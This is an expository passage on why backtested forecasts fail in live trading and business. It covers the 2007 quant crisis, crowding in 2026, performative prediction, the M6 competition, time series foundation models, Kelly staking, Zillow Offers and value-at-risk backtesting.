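In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that traded shares by computer model suffered record losses while the wider stock market hardly moved. Because the funds did not publish their trades, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple rule of the kind such funds were thought to use. Each day, the rule buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, taking larger positions in shares further from the average. It holds equal amounts long and short, so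 a general rise or fall in the market should matter little. The simulation covered nearly all American shares priced between $5 and $2,000, starting in January 1995.

The rule's profit shrank for years before the crisis. Khandani and Lo attribute this to competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. They also calculated the leverage a fund would have needed to keep earning what the rule earned in 1998, where leverage is long plus short positions divided by the fund's own capital.

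| | 1995 | 1998 | 2002 | 2006 | 2007 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily return | 1.38% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| Leverage needed to match 1998 | – | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

These returns ignore trading costs, which would have been enormous for a rule that trades thousands of shares a day, so they are useful only for comparing one period with another. The average daily return from 1995 to 2006 was about 0.55%, four times what the rule earned in 2007, while the average for 2006 alone was almost right. Including the older data made the forecast worse because the change in returns was many times larger than the noise, the opposite of the earlier example.

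Money poured in while profits fell. The two relevant types of fund in one large database managed over $160 billion at the start of 2007, and the average fund had grown from $62 million in 1994 to $229 million. Then came four unusual days:

| | August 7 | August 8 | August 9 | August 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, no added leverage | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| Rule, 8:1 leverage | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |
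| S&P 500 | +0.62% | +1.44% | −2.95% | +0.04% |

The rule lost 6.85% over the first three days and recovered most of that on the fourth. Its typical daily movement the year before had been 0.52%. A fund that started with $100 on August 7 at 8:1 leverage and kept its leverage constant had about $75 left on the evening of August 9 and $93 a day later. If it had instead halved its positions before the rebound, it would have had $84. Many funds cut their positions, and newspapers reported losses for the month of between 5% and 30% at some of the most successful firms.

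Khandani and Lo think that one or more large portfolios of this type had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage debt. The stock market rose on the first two days, so ordinary selling by investors does not explain the losses. Shares of mid-sized companies were generally hit hardest. These funds favored them because larger companies' shares offered too little profit and smaller companies' shares were too hard to trade. The quick rebound also fits this explanation, because prices moved only by forced selling tend to come back once the selling stops.

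Leverage explains how one seller could hurt so many others. Suppose selling one fund's whole portfolio moves prices by 1% against everyone with the same positions. A fund at 8:1 has $400 million long and $400 million short for each $100 million of capital, so it loses $4 million and must cut its positions by 4% to get back to 8:1. If ten equal funds do this, their combined sales equal 40% of one fund's portfolio. That moves prices by another 0.4%, and further rounds bring the total to about 1.7%. With 25 such funds, each round of selling is as large as the last, so the fall does not stop by itself. At 2:1, ten funds would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the initial 1%.

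This is crowding, in which many investors hold similar positions and one seller's trades hurt the others. Khandani and Lo conclude that crowding mattered more than any fault in the algorithms. They illustrate it with a deliberately senseless strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. If enough money followed this strategy and one large fund had to close its positions, everyone else using it would lose money, whatever its usual return.

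In "What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?", Khandani and Lo fault how the funds measured risk. The risk models took past volatility as given, although the funds together had become big enough to create volatility. The historical data contained little warning of this. In August and September 1998, when Russia's default brought down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the simulated rule made money on most days. Far less money was invested in such strategies then, and funds probably used less leverage.

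Khandani and Lo stress that all of this evidence is indirect. They tested one very simple rule and had no access to any fund's records, so they could not tell whether the first seller was forced to sell or chose to reduce its risk.

A second study by Khandani and Lo (2008) with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used finer data and dated the start of the trouble earlier. They simulated five portfolios built on well-known factors. Throughout July, the three that bought cheap shares lost steadily while the two that bought shares with rising prices or earnings gained, which suggests that someone was already selling. Records of about 805 million individual trades point to a sustained burst of selling from the market's opening on August 6 until 1 p.m.

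In the same records, a simple strategy of buying from hurried sellers and reselling soon afterwards lost money that week, though it was profitable before and again later. Khandani and Lo infer that the traders who normally buy from such sellers withdrew their capital starting on August 8, when the sellers most needed them.

### Crowded trades in 2026

Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, tracks three groups of them: stock pickers, systematic funds that trade by rule, and firms that run many strategies. From the pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. They did so three times in 2026, on February 4, July 28 and October 15, according to AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026). On October 22 all three lost more than 1% for the first time since the pandemic, according to Hedgeweek's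 *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens*.

Hedge funds' losses in July and October centred on the same shares. Stenlund (2026) writes in *Sämsta månaden på 20 år för hedgefonder* that July was the funds' worst month relative to the S&P 500 in more than 20 years. AI-linked shares had started to fall, and funds were cutting their holdings of chip makers and the largest technology companies. Hedgeweek reports in *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* that the funds sold about $23 billion of technology shares in that episode and about $20 billion in two weeks of October.

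In October the stock pickers lost 3.5% and the systematic funds lost 3.6%. It was the first month since Goldman's records began in 2016 in which both lost more than 3%. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* shows that an index of funds that aim to be independent of the market fell 2.48%, while the S&P 500 fell 0.87%.

Prices on October 15 followed the same pattern as in 2007. By mid-morning, the shares that hedge funds favoured most had fallen sharply and the ones they had shorted most had risen, according to *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. This suggests that funds were closing positions on both sides, which requires buying back shorted shares. Investors who had merely lost faith in AI would have no reason to buy them. Systematic funds had gained 0.5% the day before, when the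 other groups lost money, and were up 21.7% for the year, but on October 15 they had one of their worst days in twelve months. One Goldman banker took the year's three bad days as a sign that the funds' risk models understate such losses.

In 2007 the losses fell almost entirely on quantitative funds, and the rule recovered most of them in a day. In 2026, by contrast, stock pickers lost about as much as systematic funds, and the worse day of October came a week after the first. There was also real news, as American inflation had come in higher than expected and investors doubted whether companies could keep financing their spending on AI. A Goldman analyst whom 许 cites describes July as a clearing-out of positions and October as a selloff driven by real questions about that spending. Some of October's losses may therefore never reverse.

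Goldman's systematic group includes any fund that trades by rule, so its figures do not isolate learned forecasters. Results from Chinese quantitative funds show more directly how models that pick shares did against their own benchmarks. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) covers six long-only strategies, all of which lost more than 10% in October and trailed their indexes, by up to 4.4 points. Market-neutral versions lost 3% to 5%. The strategy tied to the CSI 2000, an index of small companies, was still 18.5 points ahead of its index for the year, even though its share selection failed in October, when many funds were selling.

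A backtest cannot show the risk that many funds hold the same shares, because price history does not record who owns them, and the funds themselves may not know. Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management, a firm that invests in hedge funds, told AsiaOne that much of the industry had been trading one theme through portfolios that looked different on paper.

### Forecasts that alter the outcome

Crowding is one case of a more general problem, in which acting on a forecast changes the data that the forecast is about. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave it a mathematical form in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let the loss be any measure of its error, such as the squared miss. An ordinary historical test estimates

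historical risk(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D₀

where D₀ is the distribution that held before anyone used the model. Once the model is in use, the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model itself:

performative risk(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

The two risks are equal only if using the model changes nothing that affects its error. Collecting more data from D₀ makes the estimate of the first risk more precise but does not narrow the gap between the two.

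Suppose that, in past data, shares with a certain signal rose by 0.50% the next day. A fund trains a model on this and buys more when the forecast is higher, and its buying pushes up the price it pays. Each extra 0.10 points of forecast costs 0.06 points of return:

actual return = 0.50% − 0.6 × forecast

The first model forecasts 0.50% and the fund earns 0.20%. The fund retrains on the new data, so the second model forecasts 0.20%. The fund now buys less and earns 0.38%. The third model therefore forecasts 0.38%, and the fund earns 0.27%. The forecasts keep alternating above and below the actual return until both settle at 0.31%, which Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point. The model is accurate again, but the edge is more than a third smaller than in the backtest.

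Forecasts do not always settle down with retraining. If the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.6, successive forecasts are 0.50%, −0.10%, 0.62% and −0.24%, and each swing is larger than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges when the data respond weakly enough to the model.

In lending, the effect can run the other way and make a forecast confirm itself. A bank that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Suppose the default rate would be 10% at the bank's old interest rates and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point of forecast risk. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 12.5% and matches the actual default rate, so the model passes every check against outcomes even though the bank's own pricing causes 2.5 points of the defaults.

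Historical data give little indication of how strongly outcomes will respond to a new model. For patterns published in academic journals, McLean and Pontiff estimate that traders caused returns to drop a further 32 percentage points after publication, which gives a rough idea of the response across the whole market. For a single fund, the response depends on its size. Le Grice's simulated portfolio had $10 million and traded large American companies at the closing price, assuming its orders would not move that price. With $5 million on each side and at most eight stocks per side, positions start at about $600,000, so the assumption is reasonable. A fund with $10 billion would need positions a thousand times larger in the same stocks and could no longer trade at the backtest's prices.

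## Does a more accurate forecast make a better trade?

Even if a forecaster stays accurate in live use and the fund trading on it is too small to move prices, the fund can lose money, because forecast error and profit measure different things. If the forecast return is 1%, a buyer gains 3% when the share returns 3% and loses 1% when it returns −1%. The forecast is off by two percentage points in both cases, so squared error treats them as equal. Profit depends on the direction and size of the move, on how the share ranks against others, and on the cost of trading.

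### When the less accurate forecaster earns more

In this example, a trader buys the share with the highest forecast and shorts the one with the lowest.

| | Actual return | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share 1 | +3% | +9% | +1.0% |
| Share 2 | +1% | +3% | −1.2% |
| Share 3 | −1% | −3% | +1.2% |
| Share 4 | −3% | −9% | −1.0% |
| Mean squared error | – | 20 | 4.4 |
| R² against a forecast of zero | – | −300% | +12% |
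| Trader's profit | – | +6 points | −2 points |

Forecaster A ranks the shares correctly but forecasts every return at three times its actual size. The trader uses only the ranking and earns 6 points. Forecaster B predicts the direction of the two largest moves correctly and keeps its forecasts small, which is enough for a positive R². But its highest and lowest forecasts are for the two shares it gets wrong.

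A simple formula shows how much the size of the forecasts matters. If returns and forecasts both average zero, the R² against a forecast of zero is

R² = 2ρk − k²

where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and returns, and k is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the returns. With a correlation of 0.05, the best possible R² is 0.25%, at k = 0.05. If the forecasts vary as much as the returns do, k is 1 and R² is −90%. Both sets of forecasts rank the shares identically, so a long-short rule earns the same from either. A trader who sizes positions in proportion to the forecast would take positions twenty times as large with the second set.

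Counting how often a forecast gets the direction right ignores the size of the gains and losses. A trading rule that gains 0.1% on each of nine days and loses 2% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses about 1.1% overall. A trade based on a correct forecast also loses money if the gain is smaller than the trading cost.

### What a small R² is worth

A forecast with a tiny R² can still be valuable if the investor uses it well. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, worked out how valuable for an investor who can hold one risky asset and cash. They split the asset's return above the risk-free rate into three parts:

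return = μ + x + ε

Here μ is the long-run average, x is the part that a predictor reveals in advance, and ε is the part that nobody can forecast. R² is the share of the return's variance that comes from x. The investor wants a high average return but dislikes variance, and γ measures how strongly. The best position, as a fraction of wealth, is then

position = (μ + x) ÷ (γ × variance of ε)

Let S be the asset's Sharpe ratio per period without any forecast. Using the forecast raises the investor's average return from S²/γ to (S² + R²)/(1 − R²)/γ. The Sharpe ratio of the portfolio is approximately

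Sharpe ratio with forecast = √((S² + R²) ÷ (1 − R²))

With a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15 (0.52 a year) and a monthly R² of 0.5%, S² is 0.0225 and the expression under the root is 0.0275 ÷ 0.995. The monthly ratio rises to 0.166, or 0.58 a year. The average return rises by 23% but the Sharpe ratio by only 11%, because the investor also takes more risk.

The usefulness of an R² therefore depends on its size relative to S². Campbell and Thompson found a squared monthly Sharpe ratio of 1.2% for shares in American data since 1871. A forecast based on the ratio of ten-year average earnings to share prices had an out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. Using it would have raised the average return by about 36%, which is 1.7 percentage points a year for an investor with γ = 3.

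The formula also helps check results that look too good. A monthly R² of 10% would raise the annual Sharpe ratio in the example from 0.52 to about 1.28 with a single asset, and Campbell and Thompson warn that investors should suspect regressions this successful of being spurious. At a daily horizon, an R² of 0.5% would raise the ratio almost as much, to about 1.24, because the investor can use the forecast about 250 times a year.

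Campbell and Thompson obtained many of their positive R² values by replacing regression outputs that made no economic sense. In the early 1930s, shares were cheap relative to earnings, but the fitted coefficient had the wrong sign, so the regression forecast that shares would do worse than cash. Setting such coefficients and any negative forecasts to zero never lowered the out-of-sample R² and almost always raised it. Hindsight may have contributed to these gains, because Campbell and Thompson checked the expected signs against the full sample.

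The formula assumes that the investor knows the true relation between predictor and return, and it ignores trading costs. In practice the investor must estimate the relation, and the error can push the measured R² below zero even when the predictor is useful. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* describes a trading rule that avoids this problem. Each month, the rule sets the position to the predictor's distance from its past average, reverses the sign if the strategy has lost money so far, and scales the result by its past volatility. When returns are predictable, the rule has a positive alpha on average, while the out-of-sample R² stays negative.

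### The M6 competition

In most studies, the researcher chooses the rule that turns forecasts into trades. The M6 competition left that choice to the participants and scored their forecasts and their portfolios separately. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and results. The organisers chose 50 shares from the S&P 500 and 50 international exchange-traded funds, and offered $300,000 in prizes. From March 2022 to early 2023, teams submitted entries before each of twelve four-week rounds, so nobody could fit an entry to the test data.

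For every asset, a team gave the probability that its return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on up to the highest. The organisers scored these forecasts with the ranked probability score:

score = (1/5) × sum over the five fifths of (O − F)²

For each fifth, F is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in that fifth or a lower one, and O is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A forecast that is one fifth off therefore gets a smaller penalty than one that is four fifths off. A perfect forecast scores zero. The benchmark was an uninformed forecast that gives every fifth a probability of 20%, which scores 0.16 on average.

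Teams also submitted a portfolio of long and short positions worth between 25% and 100% of their capital. Its score was the return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns. The benchmark held all 100 assets in equal amounts.

Of the 163 teams that took part from the first round, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecasting benchmark and 47 (28.8%) beat the investment benchmark. Eleven (6.7%) beat both, the number expected if the two were unrelated, since 23.3% of 28.8% is 6.7%. Among the 138 teams that did not copy the benchmark forecast, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04. It was 0.7 among the best fifth of teams by combined rank, but the organisers formed that group after seeing the results, and the correlation was only 0.12 among the best 5%.

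The teams had some forecasting skill. Three of them beat the benchmark forecast in all twelve rounds. A team with an even chance in each round would do that about once in 4,000 attempts. But the gains were small, and the eleven teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the benchmark forecast by at most 2.2%.

Gains of that size don't require any view on which assets will rise. Suppose half the assets are volatile, with probabilities of 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30% of finishing in each of the five groups, and the other half are less volatile, with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%. A team that knew only which assets were volatile would score 0.155, about 3% better than the benchmark, but would have no reason to prefer any asset for its return. Le Grice's evidence from next-day picks has the same weakness.

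The investment scores are harder to interpret because they depend so much on luck. Sixteen teams scored above 6.4, while the benchmark scored 0.45. Makridakis and colleagues call this a notable improvement. They describe the scores as annualized, but the returns and risks they report imply that a score is the total return over the twelve rounds divided by the standard deviation of daily returns. On that reading, a score of 6.4 corresponds to an ordinary annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. One-year ratios are so imprecise that roughly a third of unskilled portfolios would do at least that well. Makridakis and colleagues say that separating skill from luck would take a much longer test.

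Many teams did not use their own forecasts to build their portfolios. The 15 best investors put no more money into the assets they forecast accurately than into the others. Teams took more risk than the accuracy of their forecasts justified. Even the 38 teams that beat the forecasting benchmark were overconfident, because outcomes they gave a probability above 30% happened less often than they predicted.

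Averaging helped the forecasts more reliably than the portfolios. The average of the teams' forecasts beat the benchmark even with the worst teams included, but the average of their portfolios did so reliably only after the organisers removed the worst fifth of teams, which nobody could have identified in advance.

The competition's organisers reused a team's last entry if it did not submit a new one. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted new entries in all twelve rounds, and 39 submitted just once, so some of the disconnect between forecasts and portfolios may be due to teams not updating their entries.

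### Time series foundation models

The M6 teams built their own methods. Since then, companies such as Amazon and Google have released time series foundation models, which are trained on series from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested them on share returns. The figures here come from the November 2026 revision of the study, which first appeared in November 2025.

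The models forecast a share's next-day return using only its daily returns over the last 5, 21, 252 or 512 trading days. The test covered American shares from 2001 to 2023. Each day, a trading rule bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest, with half its money on each side. Some models were used as released, some were given extra training on financial data (fine-tuning), and others were trained from scratch on financial data alone. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, was included for comparison. The table shows selected results, with R² measured against a forecast of zero and Sharpe ratios before trading costs.

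| Model | Days of past returns | R² | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 512 | −0.03% | 6.39 |
| Toto, as released | 512 | −110.78% | 6.10 |
| Chronos (Large), as released | 5 | −46.86% | −3.99 |
| Chronos (Large), as released | 252 | −2.49% | 1.30 |
| Chronos (Large), fine-tuned | 252 | −1.85% | 0.07 |
| Chronos (Large), as released | 512 | −1.37% | 2.92 |
| TimesFM 2, as released | 512 | −2.80% | −0.18 |
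| TimesFM, trained from scratch | 512 | −14.75% | 3.61 |

Toto had by far the worst R² in the table, −111%, and nearly the best Sharpe ratio. By the formula above, a model gets that R² if its forecasts vary slightly more than the returns themselves. That error doesn't affect the rule's trades because the rule uses only the ranking. Fine-tuning made Chronos more accurate on 252 days of history but removed almost all of its profit. The version of TimesFM trained from scratch had larger errors than the released one but ranked shares far better.

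The amount of history changed the results as much as the choice of model did. With 5 or 21 days of history, Chronos ranked shares nearly backwards, because it expected recent moves to continue when daily returns tend to reverse. A trader could have made money by betting against the ranking, but only after seeing the results. Toto may also have done well partly because it had memorized data from the test years, a problem that the models trained from scratch avoid.

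Training on more data helped some models. TimesFM's Sharpe ratio rose from 3.61 to 7.62 when Rahimikia and colleagues trained it on returns from 94 countries and regions plus monthly company characteristics. Replacing the company characteristics with artificial series gave 7.07, so little of the gain came from the financial content of the extra data.

None of these Sharpe ratios is attainable in practice. CatBoost's was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of companies, whose shares are the most expensive to trade, and 0.16 among the largest quarter. A charge of 20 basis points a day on all positions comes to about 50% a year, which exceeds CatBoost's 47% return and lowers its Sharpe ratio to −0.47. This charge overstates the cost of positions that the rule keeps for several days. With lower charges for large companies, the ratio was 0.16 for CatBoost and 0.71 for the best of the many versions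 of TimesFM tried. Every type of model also performed worse towards the end of the test period.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, June 2026) is a smaller benchmark that measures only forecast errors. It covers the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta, forecast over the next 20 trading days in ten windows between August 2024 and February 2026. It compares six pretrained models with five neural networks trained separately on each share. Returns were calculated in two ways for each share, and pretrained models did better in eight of the ten resulting comparisons.

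But a model could win a contest just by beating the other models. Gains over a random walk, which here means forecasting a return of zero every day, were small and mostly limited to Amazon and Google. The improvement was statistically significant in only two cases, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google (p = 0.042 for each). Noguer i Alonso and Franklin ran ten such tests without correcting for the number, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction. They did not test any trading rule, so their results don't show whether the gains could cover trading costs.

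### Do very complex models forecast better?

Foundation models have millions of parameters, whereas the traditional advice in finance is to use few, to limit overfitting. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue for using more in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They prove that, under their assumptions, simple models greatly understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. The paper's earlier discussion-paper version states that both R² and the Sharpe ratio generally rise with the number of parameters.

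In their most striking test, Kelly and colleagues forecast the monthly return of the American stock market from 15 variables, such as the dividend-price ratio and the previous month's return. They apply sine and cosine functions to random combinations of these variables to create 12,000 new inputs, then fit a regression with 12,000 coefficients to 12 months of data. Countless sets of coefficients fit the 12 months perfectly, so they use the set with the smallest coefficients, which keeps the forecasts from becoming extreme. The resulting strategy performed well out of sample, largely, they say, because it anticipated recessions.

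The random combinations differ from run to run, so Kelly and colleagues averaged performance over 1,000 runs. Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned this average Sharpe ratio. Daniel Buncic found in 2025 that the advantage of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts across runs before measuring their performance. Kelly and Malamud replied that Buncic's simple models were not really simple, because averaging many simple models in effect produces a complex one.

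Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, makes a criticism that this reply does not answer, because it concerns the case of very many inputs, where the method of averaging hardly matters. Nagel shows that when a regression has more inputs than months, its forecast is always a weighted average of the returns in the training window. With 12,000 random inputs, the weight on a past month depends on how closely that month's 15 variables resemble today's. The similarity is approximately

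similarity = exp(−2 × distance²)

where distance measures how far apart the two sets of variables are. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 1.5.

Most of the 15 variables change slowly, so the month most similar to the current one is usually the one just before it, and the forecast puts the most weight on the latest returns. This is a momentum strategy applied to the whole market. In turbulent times the variables change more from month to month, so similarity falls and the strategy takes smaller positions. This explains how it could cut its holdings ahead of recessions without having learned anything about them.

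Nagel tested this explanation in three ways:

- A simple rule with no regression gave the last 12 monthly returns steadily declining weights and took smaller positions when the variables were volatile. It performed about as well as the complex model and accounted for most of its abnormal return.
- Nagel altered the market's returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. A model that learned from its training data should have bet on reversals. The complex model kept betting on momentum and had negative abnormal returns.
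- Nagel replaced the 15 variables with artificial ones that moved just as slowly and had the same changes in volatility, but carried almost no information about returns. The abnormal returns were nearly as high as with the real variables.

The second test is the strongest evidence that the model did not learn the pattern it profited from. It made money on the historical data because the method's way of weighting past months happened to suit a market with momentum. An investor using the strategy would have been betting on momentum without knowing it, and could not have counted on the model to adjust if the market started to reverse.

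Nagel's criticism is mainly about short training windows. With decades of data, the same method could sensibly forecast returns by averaging those that followed similar months in the past. Nagel adds that even decades of monthly data may be too little for a model with thousands of inputs. Forecasts for individual shares may need fewer years because each month supplies thousands of returns, which may be why Rahimikia and colleagues' models could learn useful rankings from hundreds of millions of daily returns.

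## What does it cost to act on a forecast that is too sure of itself?

Forecasts that are too large but correctly ranked do no harm to a rule that uses only their ranking. But a trader who stakes more money on larger forecasts can lose heavily even if every forecast has the right sign, because the stakes will be too big. Understating the risk does similar damage for the same reason.

### How much to stake

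Suppose a trader keeps a fixed fraction f of their capital in one asset and the rest in cash. The asset returns μ a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Over many years, the capital outgrows cash by approximately

growth = fμ − f²σ²/2

The first term is the average return on the stake. The second is the return lost to volatility when gains and losses compound. A $100 investment that gains 20% and then loses 20% is worth $96. Its average return is zero, but it has lost about 2% per period, which matches σ²/2 when σ is 20%.

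Growth is highest at f = μ/σ², a version of a rule that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. The table shows the results when a trader applies this rule to a wrong forecast of the mean. The true μ is 4% and σ is 20%. A stake above 1 means the trader borrows to invest.

| Forecast of μ | Stake | Growth the trader expects | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 1 | 2% | 2% |
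| 8% | 2 | 8% | 0% |
| 12% | 3 | 18% | −6% |

If the forecast is twice the true mean, growth is zero, even though the trader has correctly picked an asset that beats cash. If the forecast is any higher, the capital shrinks. Estimating the mean correctly but σ at 14% when it is really 20% has almost the same effect, because it also about doubles the stake.

The bank strategies Suhonen studied had a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtest and 0.31 live, so errors of this size are realistic. At those ratios, an investor who chose the stake that would maximize growth if the backtested figure were right would have lost about 30% of their capital a year. Few investors would accept the 120% annual volatility this implies, but even half that stake would have left growth barely above zero.

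Many traders stake half of what the formula recommends. They give up a quarter of the growth if the forecast is right, but growth stays positive when the forecast is too high, as long as it is less than four times the true mean.

Even an unbiased forecast leads to overbetting on average, because errors in the stake lower growth whichever way they go. If the trader estimates μ from T years of returns, and S is the asset's true Sharpe ratio, the expected growth is

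expected growth = S²/2 − 1/(2T)

Suppose an investor sizes a stake to maximize long-run growth and treats an estimated mean return as the true one. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and four years of data, the expected growth rate above the risk-free rate is exactly zero. With twenty years of data it is 10% a year, compared with 12.5% for an investor who knows the true mean. A point forecast is a single number with no statement of uncertainty, so a forecast of 4% leads to the same stake whether it comes from two years of data or fifty.

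### Zillow Offers

In 2018 the American property website Zillow began buying homes for cash, renovating them and reselling them. The business, Zillow Offers, depended on forecasting what a home would sell for three to six months later. On an earnings call on November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) told investors that it had tested its ability to do this on historical data and in many simulations. It had aimed to keep its profit on resold homes, before interest, within 2 percentage points of breakeven.

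The company made a profit of 5.76% of revenue in the second quarter of 2021 and expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Chief executive Rich Barton said that its price forecasts had been wrong in both directions by much more than it had modelled as possible.

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240 to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy (Zillow Group, 2021). It closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

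The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, or 8% of the average price of the homes sold. The overpayment was smaller, because the accounting rule also deducts the cost of selling.

Zillow took its largest risk when its forecasts were most inflated. Early in 2021, prices rose faster than its models predicted, so homes resold for more than expected, and managers decided to buy faster. Prices kept rising in the second half of the year, but much more slowly. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that by then Zillow was buying three homes for every one it sold, and its borrowing had grown from $987 million to $2.67 billion in one quarter.

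Barton said the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but not the problem of how much capital was at risk. The business needed to be perhaps 10 or 20 times larger to offer sellers fair prices and still make money. When managers put the price swings they had seen into their planning model, it predicted that the business would probably endanger the whole company at some point. In terms of the growth formula, the company had planned its stake using too small a σ.

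### When sellers choose which offers to accept

Zillow could test its pricing model on every home that sold, but it bought only the homes whose owners accepted its offer. Suppose a company's offers are right on average, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers that are too high, half of them accept, and the company overpays by an average of 4% on the homes it buys. The historical test would show no bias, because the low offers cancel out the high ones.

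Owners don't know the exact value either. If their estimates are as imprecise as the company's and they accept any offer above their estimate, the average overpayment falls to 2.8%.

Sellers may also accept a lower price for a quick sale, which lets the company cut all its offers by that amount. With owners who know the value, this gives

average overpayment ≈ 0.8 × standard deviation of errors − discount for speed

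| Standard deviation of errors | Discount owners accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 8% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 3.0% |

The business can roughly break even before costs while its errors are small and owners are in a hurry. It starts to lose money if prices become harder to forecast, or if owners can sell quickly without it.

Using data from 2013 to 2018, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* that American home-buying companies known as iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes in the same area at the same time. The companies bought nothing in the quarter of the market where a simple pricing model had the largest errors, and earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they did buy. Both findings are consistent with sellers having information that the algorithm lacks. Tomasz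 Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% can be enough to attract owners of problem homes.

Buchak and colleagues also built a model of the housing market and simulated a boom in which a typical home sells in 30 days instead of 90. Sellers then gain little from a quick offer, so owners of good homes stop accepting it. About 80% of the homes that the company rates as good and buys are actually in poor condition. The American market in 2021 was close to this simulated boom. In June of that year, the typical home found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year before.

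Selection by sellers probably cost Zillow money. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted one, which left plenty of room for this. But selection explains the sudden loss less well, because owners were already choosing which offers to accept in the second quarter, when the market was just as fast and Zillow earned 5.76%. Unexpected price rises may have hidden the overpayment then. Profit per home was also set to fall by 11 to 13 points in two quarters, while the selection effect in the example is only 3 to 4 points in total. Buchak and colleagues had no data on Zillow's 2021 offers, and decline to speculate on why it expanded when other iBuyers were cutting back.

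The slowdown in price growth hurt other iBuyers too. The median markup on homes that iBuyers resold fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter, according to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*. These figures include Zillow's own sales, so they do not separate the effect of Zillow's mistakes from the effect of the slowdown.

Managers may also have changed the algorithm's prices. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that it raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). They also alleged that the company cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then took on less work. Zillow reported a renovation backlog, which kept homes on its books longer and exposed them to more price changes. If managers did raise the offers, the algorithm's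 historical accuracy did not apply to the prices the company paid.

Zillow denied fraud and agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the shareholders' claims without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). If a judge approves the settlement, the claims may never be tested in a trial. Piskorski puts Zillow's total losses from home buying at nearly $900 million.

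Lenders face the same kind of selection. If five lenders estimate a borrower's risk with equal accuracy and the borrower takes the cheapest loan, that loan will usually come from a lender that underestimated the risk.

### Value at risk and the Basel backtest

A forecaster can report a range or a limit along with its central forecast. For trading losses, banks use a limit called value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. If a portfolio's daily results are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $4 million, its 99% value at risk is 2.33 × $4 million, or about $9.3 million. This figure does not show how large the losses will be on the worst 1% of days.

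Supervisors check these limits against actual losses, using a method from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. Under the committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts each quarter how many of the last 250 days had a loss above the limit. A correct model should average 2.5 such breaches. "Backtesting" here means checking past risk forecasts against results, not simulating a trading rule.

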